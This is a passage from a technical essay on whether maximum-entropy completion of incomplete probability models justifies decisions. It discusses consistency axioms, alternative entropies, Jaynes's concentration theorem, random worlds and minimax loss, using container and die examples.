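The choice of q matters for the die but not for the container.

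| q | Container: probability of "white sphere" | Expected utility of guessing it | Die: probability of a six | Expected gain from the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.172 | 51.6 | 0.369 | 0.11 |
| 1 (Shannon) | 0.180 | 56.2 | 0.347 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 | 0.189 | 61.8 | 0.328 | −0.02 |
| 2 (logical) | 0.200 | 68.0 | 0.310 | −0.07 |

The bet stops being worth taking at a q of about 1.35, so a decision maker who relies on the axioms needs to know whether they exclude the other values of q.

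The disagreement is about system independence. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) distinguishes the requirement that joint and separate treatments agree from "strong system independence", under which disjoint systems always get independent distributions. Only the strong version leads to Shannon's entropy. Jizba and Korbel say that Shore and Johnson's proof used the strong version and so assumed more than their axiom states. This criticism fits the axiom's one-sentence summary but not its formal statement, which already makes the joint distribution the product of the separate ones.

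The more important question is whether requiring the product is reasonable. Jizba and Korbel object that having no information about an interaction is different from knowing that there is none. The guesser at the container has no information about an interaction, but doesn't know that there is none.

The best reply is in *Maximum Entropy* (2009), which starts with someone who already believes that two systems are independent. If new information about each one gives her no reason to drop that belief, she should keep it. This is sensible advice for revising an opinion, but the guesser never held the opinion that colour and shape are independent. It comes from the equal starting probabilities, since giving each of the four combinations a quarter already makes colour and shape independent.

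The axiom can be weakened, but not all the weaker versions admit the same rules. One version applies only when independence is itself one of the constraints. Every member of Uffink's family satisfies it. For independent systems, the quantity that each member maximises is the product of its values for the two systems, so maximising it jointly or separately gives the same result. But this version doesn't apply when a person doesn't know whether the systems are independent.

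Korbel (2026), in the review *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, describes an intermediate version. If she completes the joint model and then looks at one system alone, she should get the same distribution as if she had completed that system separately. Korbel writes that this requirement allows the broad family, but a calculation with the die and the coin contradicts this. At q = 1.5, the probability of a six is 0.328 when she completes the die alone and 0.331 when she completes it jointly with the coin by the same rule, although no constraint connects the two. If a bet on a six were worth taking only above a probability of 0.33, she would take it if somebody had mentioned the coin and decline it otherwise. Paris and Vencovská's principle of irrelevant information excludes this, and that principle seems much harder to give up than the product rule.

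For the container, though, the intermediate version does not narrow down t. The constraints already fix the probabilities of colour and shape, so every t from 0 to 0.3 satisfies it.

### The dispute over other entropies

Physicists took up the question because some strongly correlated systems do not fit the distributions that Shannon's entropy produces. In 2013 Steve Pressé and colleagues used Shore and Johnson's axioms to argue that entropies such as Tsallis's introduce biases that the data do not support. In the container example, completing the model with Tsallis's entropy at q = 2 makes 67 percent of white objects spheres but only 57 percent of black ones, although nobody reported a connection between color and shape.

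Tsallis replied in *Conceptual Inadequacy of the Shore and Johnson Axioms* (2015) that the axioms are inadequate for wide classes of strongly correlated systems. Pressé and colleagues rejected this and defended their reading in *Reply to C. Tsallis Conceptual Inadequacy of the Shore and Johnson* (2015).

Jizba and Korbel choose between the entropies by how quickly the number of accessible states grows with the size of the system. They accept Shannon's where the growth is exponential, as it is for dice, where one die has 6 states, two have 36 and three have 216. Where the growth is slower or faster, they argue, the product rule loses its justification. However, exponential growth does not guarantee independence. In the container, all four combinations of colour and shape are possible at any t between 0 and 0.3, but colour and shape are independent at only one of those values.

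One of their examples from quantum physics involves two qubits, the basic units of quantum information. The only constraint is the mean b of a measurement on the pair. When b is between about 0.41 and 0.5, Shannon's rule predicts that the qubits are entangled, meaning that they share a specifically quantum correlation, even though an unentangled state fits the same constraint. Someone who tried to use that entanglement for communication might find that it wasn't there. Rules with q of 2 or more avoid this mistake. But the axiom covers only separate information about separate systems, and this measurement involves both qubits at once. The example is better evidence that the state of greatest entropy can contain something a user would not want to assume.

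Their other example is the momenta of particles from high-energy proton collisions. A q between 1.05 and 1.10 fits these best, which Jizba and Korbel trace to temperatures that vary from one collision to the next, making the particles within a collision correlated. The fit supports using those values for proton collisions, but it doesn't help someone choose a q before seeing any data.

*Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data* (Oikonomou and Bagci, 2019) argues that the Rényi entropy breaks both system independence and subset independence. The example of the die and the coin confirms that it breaks system independence. However, it satisfies subset independence as described above, because each group of states contributes its own sum of powers, so information about one group does not change the shares within the others.

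If q is not 1, we need some way to choose it. In *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2025), Somazzi and Garlaschelli add the axiom that it should be impossible to infer q from a completely uniform distribution. Within the families they examine, only the Rényi entropy satisfies this axiom, and they then estimate q from data. This is useful for a physicist with many observations, but there is nothing to estimate q from when we have only a single container and two marginals.

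Korbel's review recommends choosing an entropy based on the structure and physical properties of the system, but a decision maker with an incomplete probability model often does not know that structure. The critics have shown that consistency alone does not require her to assume independence. However, they have not offered a better-supported value of q, and most of the alternatives let unrelated facts affect the result.

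In an undated abstract, Dimitrov alleges logical or technical flaws in Shore and Johnson's proof and in Paris and Vencovská's. Dimitrov also criticises Uffink's objections but accepts his conclusion.

### Is subset independence obvious?

System independence has drawn most of the criticism, but subset independence has problems too. *Uncertain Reasoning using Maximum Entropy Inference* (Hunter, 2013) discusses one of its consequences, which is that if a person learns only new probabilities for a set of exclusive cases, her probabilities conditional on each case must not change.

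Hunter's counterexample, which he takes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, concerns a coin that probably came from the US mint. Someone learns that its physical chance of landing heads on the next flip is 2/3. The axiom requires her probability that the coin came from the mint, given that it lands heads, to stay the same. But that probability should fall, because the mint does not make coins that biased. Learning the coin's chance of heads tells her a lot about where it came from, even though seeing it land heads once would tell her almost nothing.

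In his other example, a person must decide which of two doors to open, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a princess. A growl raises her probability that the tiger is behind door 1 from 0.5 to 0.8. Because she acts on what she believes, she is now less likely to open door 1 given that the tiger is there, but the axiom would keep this conditional probability fixed.

A supporter of maximum entropy can answer both cases by defining the states more carefully. The state should include the coin's physical chance of heads, so that learning this chance is learning a fact about the coin. It should leave out the choice of door, since decision theory normally treats actions separately from states. Hunter himself thinks a plausible response exists. But he concludes that the axiom is not obvious enough to prove anything, and that accepting it because maximum entropy satisfies it would be circular.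 He prefers the older argument that maximum entropy adds the least information.

### More than one maximally uncertain distribution

That older argument has its own difficulty, because we cannot always rank distributions by uncertainty. In an order called *majorization*, one distribution is more uncertain than another if we can reach it by moving probability from likelier states to less likely ones, each time by less than the gap between them. We cannot compare some pairs this way. Hack (2023), in *Order-theoretic models for decision-making*, treats this order as the basic notion of uncertainty and Shannon entropy as a proxy for it. A single number cannot represent the order faithfully in general, because numbers also rank the pairs that the order leaves unranked.

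In the container, raising t moves probability from black spheres to black cylinders and from white cylinders to white spheres. Below t = 0.15, both moves go from a likelier state to a less likely one, so the distribution at 0.15 is more uncertain than any at a lower t. Above 0.25, lowering t has the same effect. Between these values, one move makes the distribution more even and the other makes it less even, and the order ranks none of these distributions above another. Every t from 0.15 to 0.25 therefore gives a maximally uncertain distribution. Within that range, Shannon's entropy is highest at 0.18 and logical entropy is highest at 0.20.

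All of these values are above the crossing point of 0.089. "White sphere" has an expected utility of at least 38.5 across the range, and no other guess exceeds 2.85. A guesser who is willing to act on some maximally uncertain distribution can therefore choose without taking sides on the axioms. She can't do this with the die, because Shannon's distribution and the logical one are both maximally uncertain but lead to different decisions about the bet.

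### What the theorems give a decision maker

Golan and Perloff (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Partially Identified Problems*, recommend maximum entropy for choosing policies when the data are consistent with several answers. The first advantage they list is its axiomatic basis, but the axioms are about distributions, and none of them involves an action or a utility.

The uniqueness axiom makes completion necessary. Someone who keeps every distribution consistent with the constraints still treats relabelled problems alike, and unrelated facts about a coin do not change the range of probabilities she allows for the die. She violates uniqueness, but the theorems give her no reason to accept it, since they only show which distribution to choose if she must choose one.

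Continuity does not carry over from probabilities to actions either. Under maximum entropy, the bet on a six is barely worth taking if the die's average is 4.44 and not quite worth taking if it is 4.43. The completed probabilities hardly differ, so switching between taking and declining the bet makes almost no difference to the expected payoff calculated from them. But both averages allow the real probability of a six to be anywhere from zero to more than two thirds, so the actual gain or loss from switching could be large.

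The axioms also do not limit losses. If only 5 percent of the objects in the container are white spheres, the guesser who follows every axiom still chooses "white sphere" and loses 20.5 per guess on average. Relabelling the states or dividing up the problem differently would not change her choice. To make the completion depend on the stakes, she would have to replace Shannon's entropy with an entropy built from the losses in her own decision.

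## Are most of the possible distributions close to the maximum-entropy one?

Jaynes also defended Shannon's measure without axioms, using a counting argument. Suppose the container holds ten objects, numbered 1 to 10, of which seven are black and six are spheres. There are 25,200 ways to give each object a colour and a shape that fit those totals. The number of white spheres varies among them.

| White spheres | Fillings | Share of all fillings | Best guess |
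|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 840 | 3% | Black sphere |
| 1 | 7,560 | 30% | White sphere |
| 2 | 12,600 | 50% | White sphere |
| 3 | 4,200 | 17% | White sphere |

The average number of white spheres over all the fillings is exactly 1.8, which matches the maximum-entropy value of t = 0.18. "White sphere" is the best guess in 97 percent of the fillings. If the container holds 100 objects in the same proportions, it is the best guess in all but about 1 in 90,000 fillings.

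### Why high-entropy frequencies have more sequences

Take a sequence of N tosses, draws or numbered objects, each with one of n outcomes, and let fᵢ be the share with outcome i. The number of sequences with exactly these shares is the multinomial coefficient

W = N! / ((Nf₁)! × (Nf₂)! × … × (Nfₙ)!).

Stirling's approximation puts ln k! at about k ln k − k when k is large. Substituting it for each factorial and using the fact that the shares add up to 1, almost everything cancels, leaving

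ln W ≈ −N Σ fᵢ ln fᵢ = N H(f).

The number of sequences with frequencies f grows like exp(N H(f)), where H is Shannon's entropy in natural logarithms. When N is large, a small difference in entropy therefore makes a large difference in the number of sequences. For the die with an average of 4.5, Jaynes's distribution has an entropy of 1.614, and the one that maximises logical entropy has 1.595. Over 1,000 tosses, Jaynes's frequencies occur in tens of millions of times as many sequences as the other distribution's. Someone who accepts this counting argument has a reason to prefer Shannon's measure that doesn't depend on Shore and Johnson's product rule.

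This result is about sequences, but it is easy to mistake for one about distributions. In *Explicit Bounds for Entropy Concentration under Linear Constraints*, Oikonomou and Grünwald (2011) warn against confusing the number of ways to construct an object with the number of objects. In their smallest example, five balls can go into three bins in 243 ways, which produce 21 different sets of frequencies. Only 6 of the 21 sets, the most even ones, account for 150 of the 243 ways. In the container of 100 objects, the number of white spheres can be anything from 0 to 30, and 9 of those 31 possible mixes favour "black sphere".

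Schramm and Greiner write that a randomly chosen member of the consistent set will very probably be close to the maximum-entropy distribution. That is true if someone picks a sequence at random and works out its frequencies, but not if she picks t at random between 0 and 0.3.

### Jaynes's concentration theorem

Jaynes worked out how tightly the sequences cluster. Let ΔH be the amount by which the entropy of a sequence's frequencies falls short of the maximum. His *concentration theorem* concerns all sequences that satisfy m constraints, besides the requirement that the shares add up to 1. When N is large, 2NΔH approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with n − m − 1 degrees of freedom across these sequences. (A chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom describes the sum of k squared independent standard normal variables.)

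The die shows where this comes from. In the completed distribution p, the logarithm of each face's probability is a straight-line function of its number of spots, so its average is the same for all frequencies with a mean of 4.5. This makes ΔH equal to the relative entropy of f from p. For frequencies close to p, that gives

2NΔH ≈ Σ (Nfᵢ − Npᵢ)² / (Npᵢ),

which is the chi-squared statistic that statisticians use to compare observed counts with expected ones. The six faces have four degrees of freedom, because the total and the mean each remove one. Jaynes found the connection by accident. In *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima* (1979) he recalls rechecking some calculations on old dice data and noticing that NΔH was half of chi-squared in every case.

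A chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom has 95 percent of its probability below 9.49. For 1,000 tosses, ΔH is therefore at most 9.49/2,000, or about 0.005, in 95 percent of the sequences with a mean of 4.5. Their entropy is between 1.609 and the maximum of 1.614. The bet on a six is good only if more than a third of the tosses are sixes, and the same approximation shows how often it would be a bad one.

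| Tosses | Entropy shortfall in 95% of sequences | Share of sixes in 95% of sequences | Sequences in which the bet loses on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | up to 0.047 | 0.28 to 0.41 | 37% |
| 1,000 | up to 0.005 | 0.33 to 0.37 | 9% |
| 10,000 | up to 0.0005 | 0.34 to 0.35 | about 1 in 100,000 |

At 100 tosses, more than a third of the sequences go against the maximum-entropy decision. The completed probability of 0.347 is so close to the threshold that it takes thousands of tosses before the sequences cluster tightly enough for nearly all of them to agree with that decision.

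Oikonomou and Grünwald complain that the older proofs support maximum entropy "more in principle than in practice", because those proofs never specify how large N must be. Their own bounds do specify this, and they also let the constraints hold approximately. Otherwise a constraint such as f₁ + f₂ = 1/139 would rule out every sequence whose length isn't a multiple of 139. The die example needs this tolerance too. *Explicit Bounds for Entropy Concentration under Linear Constraints* rounds Jaynes's distribution to 55, 79, 114, 165, 240 and 347 tosses out of 1,000, which gives a mean of 4.497 instead of 4.5. The general bounds are useful only when N is much larger than the number of possible outcomes. This is hard to satisfy in models with many variables, since 20 yes-or-no features already have over a million combinations.

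Counts of sequences can be turned into probabilities if we know how the sequence was generated. Suppose each draw comes independently from a known distribution q, and the draws have a certain average. Van Campenhout and Cover proved in 1981 that, as the number of draws N grows, the probabilities for any one of those draws approach the distribution that has this average and the least relative entropy from q. Grünwald (2008), in *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game*, generalises both this *conditional limit theorem* and Jaynes's result. *Probably Random* uses Stirling's approximation to show that the probability of observing frequencies f falls roughly like exp(−ND), where D is the relative entropy of f from q. Among the frequencies that fit the average, those closest to q are therefore by far the most probable. If a fair die averages 4.5 over a very long run, a toss picked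 from that run is a six with probability 0.347. But if q is the logical-entropy distribution, which already has a mean of 4.5, the probability stays at 0.310.

### Random worlds

The counting so far concerns frequencies, but a decision often concerns one individual. *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy* (Grove, Halpern and Koller, 1994) uses the example of a doctor who must decide whether to give antibiotics to a patient named Eric. She knows that all patients with hepatitis have jaundice, about 80 percent of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, about a quarter of all patients have blue eyes, and Eric is a child with jaundice.

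A *world* specifies which of N individuals have each property and which one is Eric. The random-worlds method treats all worlds as equally likely and discards those that conflict with what the doctor knows. Her degree of belief that Eric has hepatitis is the share of the remaining worlds in which he has it, as N grows without limit. Here it is 0.8. Her degree of belief that he has both hepatitis and blue eyes is 0.2, the product of 0.8 and 0.25. The statistics have to be approximate, because "exactly 80 percent" would imply that the number of patients with jaundice is a multiple of five. Grove and colleagues let N grow first and only then shrink the margin of error to zero.

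The link with entropy depends on *unary* predicates, such as "has jaundice", which describe one individual at a time. With k unary predicates there are 2ᵏ combinations of properties, and every statement in such a language reduces to a condition on these combinations, mainly on the share of individuals that has each one. The number of worlds with given shares is again a multinomial coefficient, so worlds near the maximum-entropy shares far outnumber the others.

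This also explains why maximum entropy treats an upper limit as an estimate. If all we know is that at most 30 percent of people have some property, the random-worlds method gives a particular person a 0.3 probability of having it. Among 1,000 people, there are 43 percent as many worlds where 299 have the property as worlds where 300 do, and each further drop of one person cuts the number of worlds by more than half. So in almost every world the limit allows, the number of people with the property is within a few of 300.

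Counting worlds can give an answer when the completed distribution doesn't. Suppose penguins are a vanishingly small share of all animals, almost no penguins fly, and Tweety is a penguin. In the limit, the completed distribution gives penguins a probability of zero, so the conditional probability that a penguin flies is undefined. Counting worlds still gives the sensible answer that Tweety almost certainly doesn't fly.

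The two methods disagree much more once the language has *binary* predicates, which relate two individuals, such as "x infected y". "Everybody caught the disease from somebody" cannot be reduced to shares of people with certain properties. There are also far more possible facts about relations than about properties, since N people form N² ordered pairs. Suppose there are ten people, only registered users can read files, and only registered users' files can be read. Nothing else is known about who is registered, so maximum entropy over "registered" and "unregistered" gives each person a probability of one half of being registered. If all ten are registered, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns of who can read whose files. If nine are registered, there are 10 × 2⁸¹, about 52,000 times fewer. Almost every world therefore has everybody registered, even though that distribution has zero entropy. Grove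 and colleagues suspect that maximum entropy "has no role whatsoever" once the knowledge includes relations.

### Are the sequences equally likely?

A count supports a belief only if the things counted are about equally likely. Giving every sequence of tosses the same probability assumes that the die is fair and the tosses are independent. But fewer than one in 10⁷⁷ runs of 1,000 tosses of a fair die would average 4.5, so anyone who saw that average would conclude that the die is loaded.

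The argument still holds for some kinds of loading. If each face is more probable than the one before by a constant ratio, all sequences with the same total are still equally likely. However, Jaynes's own solution has this form, and a die loaded in another way may never show a six.

Equal weights cause even more trouble for predicting the next toss, which is what Jaynes originally asked about. If every sequence of 1,001 tosses is equally likely, the first 1,000 results don't change the probabilities for the last one. A six has a probability of one sixth whatever the earlier average was, and the bet loses 0.5 on average. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates*, illustrates this with a "poorly informed robot" from Jaynes's textbook. The robot gives every sequence of two-way outcomes the same probability, so its prediction stays at one half no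 matter what it observes.

Jaynes gets 0.347 for the next toss only by assuming that the past average also constrains the future one. Uffink (1996) finds his argument for that assumption unsatisfactory and shows that other ways of turning data into constraints lead to very different probabilities.

Pittarelli objects that the concentration theorem has no bearing on how likely any of the frequencies are. High-entropy frequencies may be inherently less likely to occur, and he suspects that this seems unnatural only because people are used to fair dice and coins. This could easily be true of the container. If a workshop paints the objects in batches, one shape at a time, colour and shape will usually be connected, even if few of the possible ways to fill the container show a strong connection.

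The weights can matter even when they don't change the guess. Suppose the guesser facing 100 objects assigns equal probability to each of the 31 possible mixes instead of to each filling. The average t is then 0.15, and she still guesses "white sphere". But she now thinks there is a 29 percent chance that "black sphere" is the better guess, compared with about 1 in 90,000 before. Learning the true mix before guessing would be worth up to 8.7 units of utility to her, compared with less than a thousandth of a unit when the fillings have equal weight. The two marginals give her no reason to prefer either weighting.

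### What remains for a single decision?

The counting argument is somewhat persuasive for a one-off decision when a large population really exists and the decision maker has no reason to think the individual is unusual. Eric is one of many patients, so the doctor can treat him as a typical child with jaundice. Grove and colleagues point out that applying the argument to an individual goes beyond the physics that inspired the method, since physicists generally don't use statistical mechanics to describe the properties of a single particle.

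Many decisions have no such population. For example, global warming will either exceed four degrees by 2080 or not, and there are no repetitions to count. Oikonomou and Grünwald note that the balls in their bins can also stand for small equal portions of probability, so placing them builds a distribution without repeated events. Most ways of placing the portions then give nearly the maximum-entropy distribution. But nothing in the world corresponds to placing them, and whoever does the counting chooses both the equal weights and the number of portions.

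Schramm and Greiner nevertheless regard the concentration theorem as the "best possible justification for decisions" based on maximum entropy. Jaynes had already given an answer that does not rely on repetition. In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957), he argued that a noncommittal distribution gives the best estimates the available information allows, whether or not experiments agree with them. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024) likewise argues that the method is the least likely to bias an estimate because it adds so little information.

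This answer explains why someone with no idea how the container was filled might estimate 0.18, but it doesn't justify the near-certainty that the counts seem to support. To be almost sure that "white sphere" is the right guess, she needs a reason to think the fillings are about equally likely, and the claim that she has added no information is not such a reason.

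## Does it protect against the worst case?

Someone can defend a completion as safe without claiming that it is probably close to the truth. The argument is that acting on it can't go too badly, whichever consistent distribution is the true one. A theorem supports this argument for one kind of loss, but the guesser at the container faces a different kind.

### A game against Nature

The theorem comes from game theory. Topsøe (2014), in *A Quantitative Theory of Cognition with Applications*, recalls that he and Pfaffelhuber found the argument independently and that later authors often overlooked their work. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, trace the result to Topsøe's 1979 work and extend it to other loss functions.

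The game has two players, a decision maker and an imaginary opponent called Nature. Nature picks a distribution p from the consistent set. Without knowing p, the decision maker announces a distribution q, which need not be in that set. A state x then occurs with probability p(x), and her loss is −log q(x), called the *log loss*. If she gave that state a probability of one half, her loss is 1 bit. If she gave it one eighth, her loss is 3 bits, and if she gave it zero, her loss is infinite.

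Her expected loss is −Σ p(x) log q(x). This equals the entropy of p plus the relative entropy of p from q, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. If she knew p, she would therefore announce it, and her expected loss would be its entropy. Since she doesn't know p, she can assume, in Topsøe's phrase, that "what can go wrong does go wrong" and look for the q with the smallest *worst-case expected loss*, meaning the largest expected loss that any distribution in the consistent set would give her.

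Suppose she announces the distribution with t = 0.10 for the container. Her expected loss is 1.53 bits if the true t is 0 and 2.23 bits if it is 0.30. If she announces the maximum-entropy distribution instead, her expected loss is 1.85 bits at every t. Under that announcement, the loss is 0.585 bits higher for a black cylinder than for a black sphere, and 0.585 bits lower for a white sphere than for a white cylinder. Raising t replaces black spheres with black cylinders and white cylinders with white spheres in equal numbers, so the two changes in loss cancel.

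### Why no other announcement guarantees less

Grünwald and Dawid's proof for constraints on means takes only a few lines. The completed distribution has the exponential form that Lagrange's method gave,

p\*(x) = exp(λ₁f₁(x) + … + λₘfₘ(x)) / Z,

so the loss from announcing it is ln Z − Σₖ λₖfₖ(x). Every p in the consistent set gives fₖ the same mean, Fₖ. The expected loss under any such p is therefore

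−Σ p(x) ln p\*(x) = ln Z − Σₖ λₖFₖ.

The right-hand side does not contain p, so the expected loss is the same for every distribution p in the consistent set. The set includes p\*, and the expected loss under p\* is its entropy, H(p\*), so every p in the set has expected loss H(p\*).

The entropy of any p in the set is the lowest expected loss achievable under p. It is therefore at most the expected loss under p from announcing p\*, which is H(p\*), so p\* has the greatest entropy in the set.

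It also follows that p\* has the smallest worst-case expected loss, which is exactly H(p\*). Any other announcement q has an expected loss greater than H(p\*) when Nature picks p\*, so its worst case is also greater.

The rules allowed the decision maker to announce a distribution outside the consistent set. The proof assumes that some distribution of this exponential form satisfies the constraints, an assumption that can fail at the extremes. If Jaynes's die averaged exactly 6, for example, no distribution of this form would fit, but only one distribution would be possible anyway.

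For the average of 4.5, each additional spot lowers the loss by 0.535 bits, so the expected loss depends only on the average number of spots. The expected loss is 2.33 bits both for a die that shows only 4 and 5, equally often, and for one that shows 6 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.3.

When a constraint only gives a range, the expected loss may vary, but the maximum-entropy distribution still has the smallest worst-case expected loss. If a probability lies between 0.7 and 0.8, announcing 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.88 bits when the true value is 0.7 and 0.76 bits when it is 0.8.

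The result requires a consistent set without gaps. Suppose the walker knows that the probability of rain is either 0.1 or 0.9. If she announces one of these values and the other is true, her expected loss is about 3 bits, but if she announces 0.5, which she knows is wrong, it is 1 bit in either case. This gives some support to Williamson's practice of filling in the interval between such values. For any fixed announcement, the expected loss is linear in the true probability, so filling in the interval never increases the worst-case expected loss.

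### When log loss is the real stake

Grünwald and Dawid name two activities in which log loss is clearly the appropriate measure, coding and Kelly gambling.

Suppose a clerk records a long series of draws from the container, replacing the object each time. His code gives each result a string of zeros and ones, and no string may be the beginning of another. A string of length k corresponds to a probability of 2^−k, so the average string length is an expected log loss. Strings have whole-number lengths, but the clerk can bring the average per draw as close as he likes to the theoretical value by coding long blocks of draws together.

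A code built for the completed distribution then needs about 1.85 bits per draw, whatever t is, and no other code has a lower worst case. If the clerk knew that t was 0, he would need only 1.30 bits. Not knowing t therefore adds 0.56 bits per draw in that case, which equals the entropy shortfall ΔH in Jaynes's concentration theorem.

In *Kelly gambling*, a gambler bets repeatedly and tries to make her wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. Suppose a bookmaker pays four times the stake on whichever combination of colour and shape comes up. Before each draw, the gambler divides all her money among the four combinations. If she puts a share q(x) on the combination that occurs, her wealth is multiplied by 4q(x). Her long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of this multiplier, so her wealth grows faster when her average log loss is lower.

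If she divides her money according to the completed distribution, her wealth grows by about 11 percent per draw in the long run, whatever t is. If she uses t = 0.10 instead, her wealth per draw grows by 39 percent when the true t is 0 but shrinks by 14 percent when the true t is 0.30.

If the payouts are unequal, the gambler's safest division of her money minimises relative entropy from a distribution proportional to one divided by each payout, which can differ from the maximum-entropy distribution. So even in gambling, where log loss measures what is really at stake, the safe choice can depend on the payouts as well as the evidence.

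### Each loss has its own entropy

Grünwald (2013), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, argues that the game is a more natural interpretation of maximum entropy than the usual one, and he notes that different games have different worst-case-optimal strategies. Grünwald and Dawid turn this observation into a general theory. For log loss, the entropy of p is the lowest expected loss that someone who knows p can achieve. They use this as the definition of entropy for any loss L(x, a), where a is an action:

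H_L(p) = the minimum over a of Σ p(x) L(x, a).

Three tasks involving the container give three different entropies.

| Task | Loss | Entropy | Value of t at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce a distribution | Log loss | Shannon's | 0.18 |
| Announce a distribution | Squared loss | 1 − Σ p² | 0.20 |
| Guess the combination | 1 if wrong, 0 if right | 1 − the largest probability | 0.25 |

*Squared loss*, also called the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between each state's announced probability and its outcome, which is 1 if the state occurred and 0 otherwise. Its entropy is the logical entropy from the dispute over Jaynes's die, so someone who prefers logical entropy to Shannon's can be seen as guarding against a different loss. Grünwald and Dawid explain that, under some conditions, any concave function of the distribution is the entropy of some decision problem. From this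 perspective, the choice of entropy depends on the purpose, whereas the consistency axioms were supposed to single out one entropy for every purpose.

Squared loss also treats unlikely states differently from log loss. In one of Grünwald and Dawid's examples, a quantity can be −1, 0 or 1. If its mean is 0.8, the safest announcement under squared loss gives −1 a probability of zero, even though the constraint allows it. Maximizing Shannon entropy gives it about 0.03. A zero is dangerous under log loss because the penalty is infinite if that state occurs, whereas squared loss never exceeds 2.

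For the third task, *zero-one loss*, the entropy peaks where "black sphere" and "black cylinder" both have a probability of 0.35. The safest policy is to say "black" every time and toss a fair coin for the shape. This guess is right with probability 0.35, whatever t is. Under Shannon's completion, "black sphere" is the most likely combination, at 0.42, but someone who always guesses it is right only 30 percent of the time if all the white objects are spheres. The guesser tosses a fair coin even though 60 percent of the objects are known to be spheres, because the proportion of spheres among the black objects is unknown.

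An entropy in this sense need not measure how even a distribution is. Suppose the task is to estimate the number of spots on the next toss of Jaynes's die, and the loss is the square of the error. The best estimate under any distribution is its mean, so the entropy is the variance. For dice that average 4.5, the safe estimate is 4.5, and the die with the greatest variance shows 6 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.3, which is far from even.

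### How the general theorem works

Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, and the consistent set includes its boundary and every mixture of its distributions. Grünwald and Dawid show that some action, possibly a random mixture of several, then has the smallest worst-case expected loss. This action also minimises expected loss under a distribution that maximises the decision's own entropy.

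The container shows why. The expected loss of each action is a straight line when plotted against t. The entropy is the height of the lowest line at each t, and the lowest of several straight lines can never curve upwards. If its peak is at a point where a rising line and a falling line cross, the decision maker can mix the two actions so that their slopes cancel. Her expected loss then equals the height of the peak at every t. Nobody can promise a smaller loss, because at the peak itself every action loses at least that much. (If the peak is at one end of the range or on a flat line, a single action gives the same guarantee.)

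Maximizing entropy does not always settle the decision. For a bet on heads or tails with zero-one loss and a coin of completely unknown bias, the maximum-entropy distribution is a fair coin. Against a fair coin, every way of randomizing between the two guesses has the same expected loss, but only guessing each side with equal probability protects against the worst case if the coin may be biased. Grünwald and Dawid write that finding the maximum-entropy distribution is "of no help whatsoever" in this case.

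The umbrella example has a similar problem. The two actions tie under the completed distribution, even though taking the umbrella is clearly safer. Taking it is worth 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it has an expected value of only 3 if rain has probability 0.7.

Different loss functions sometimes share a worst-case-optimal strategy. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) examines the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors and a quizmaster opens another to reveal that the prize is not there. The missing number is how often the quizmaster opens each of the other two doors when the contestant has already picked the right one. Opening them equally often is his only worst-case-optimal strategy under log loss and squared loss. It is also optimal under zero-one loss, but so is every other strategy. A contestant who always switches wins two thirds of the time whichever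 strategy the quizmaster uses.

### What would protect the guesser?

The guesser's own payoffs define another entropy. If loss is negative utility, this entropy at each t is minus the expected utility of the best guess. It peaks where that expected utility is lowest, at t = 54/605, or about 0.089, whereas Shannon entropy peaks at 0.18. At t = 54/605, "black sphere" and "white sphere" are equally good guesses, each with an expected utility of 2.66.

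Because the two guesses tie at that point, she needs to find the right mixture. Raising t lowers the expected utility of "black sphere" at a rate of 15 and raises that of "white sphere" at a rate of 590. If she guesses "white sphere" with probability w, the two effects cancel when

15(1 − w) = 590w,

which gives w = 15/605, or about 2.5 percent. She says "black sphere" the other 97.5 percent of the time. The mixture's expected utility at t = 0 is 4(1 − w) − 50w = 4 − 54w, or 2.66, and it stays there at every other t.

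| Policy | t = 0 | t = 0.089 | t = 0.18 | t = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "White sphere" (Shannon's completion) | −50 | 2.66 | 56.2 | 127 |
| "Black sphere" | 4 | 2.66 | 1.3 | −0.5 |
| "Black cylinder" | 0.1 | 1.08 | 2.08 | 3.4 |
| The mixture | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

No policy can guarantee more than 2.66, because no guess is worth more than that at t = 0.089. "Black cylinder" has the best guarantee of any unmixed guess, at only 0.1, and "white sphere" has the worst of all four. The completed distribution is the safest one to announce under log loss, but acting on it risks the largest expected loss in the table.

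Taking the bet on Jaynes's die has an expected loss of 1 if the die never shows a six, while declining is always worth 0. Someone who wants protection from the worst case would therefore decline, without having to choose between Shannon's entropy and logical entropy.

### The price of protection

The mixture's guarantee comes with an expected utility about 53.5 units lower than that of "white sphere" at t = 0.18, and more than 124 units lower at t = 0.30. Its advantage over "white sphere" is at most 52.7 units. If the only possible values were t = 0 and t = 0.18, the guesser would have to think t = 0 slightly more likely than not for the mixture to have the higher expected utility. A guesser who gives even modest weight to the counts of possible fillings would not think the guarantee worth the loss.

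The guarantee also applies only before she randomises. About one time in forty, her randomising device selects "white sphere", and she must then make a guess whose expected utility could be −50. If she considers the worst case again at that point, she'll want to change her mind. The guarantee also doesn't limit what she can lose on a single draw, because it covers only the average over draws and the device's choices. If no white objects are spheres, "black sphere" loses 5 units on 40 percent of draws.

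The value 0.089 also isn't an estimate of how many white spheres there are, because it depends on the prize. If the prize for a correct "white sphere" were 200 instead of 540, the entropy would peak at t = 0.15, and the safest policy would mix "black sphere" and "black cylinder", even though the container would be the same. Someone who treated these peaks as beliefs would have to revise her opinion of the container whenever the prize changed.

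Grünwald and Dawid recommend neither maximum entropy nor the worst-case rule. They write that minimax methods, which minimise the largest expected loss, are "not without problems". They also accept that maximum entropy's conflict with Bayesian conditioning carries over to their generalised entropies. One referee told them they had "spread" this problem "to a new level of abstraction and generality" rather than resolved it.

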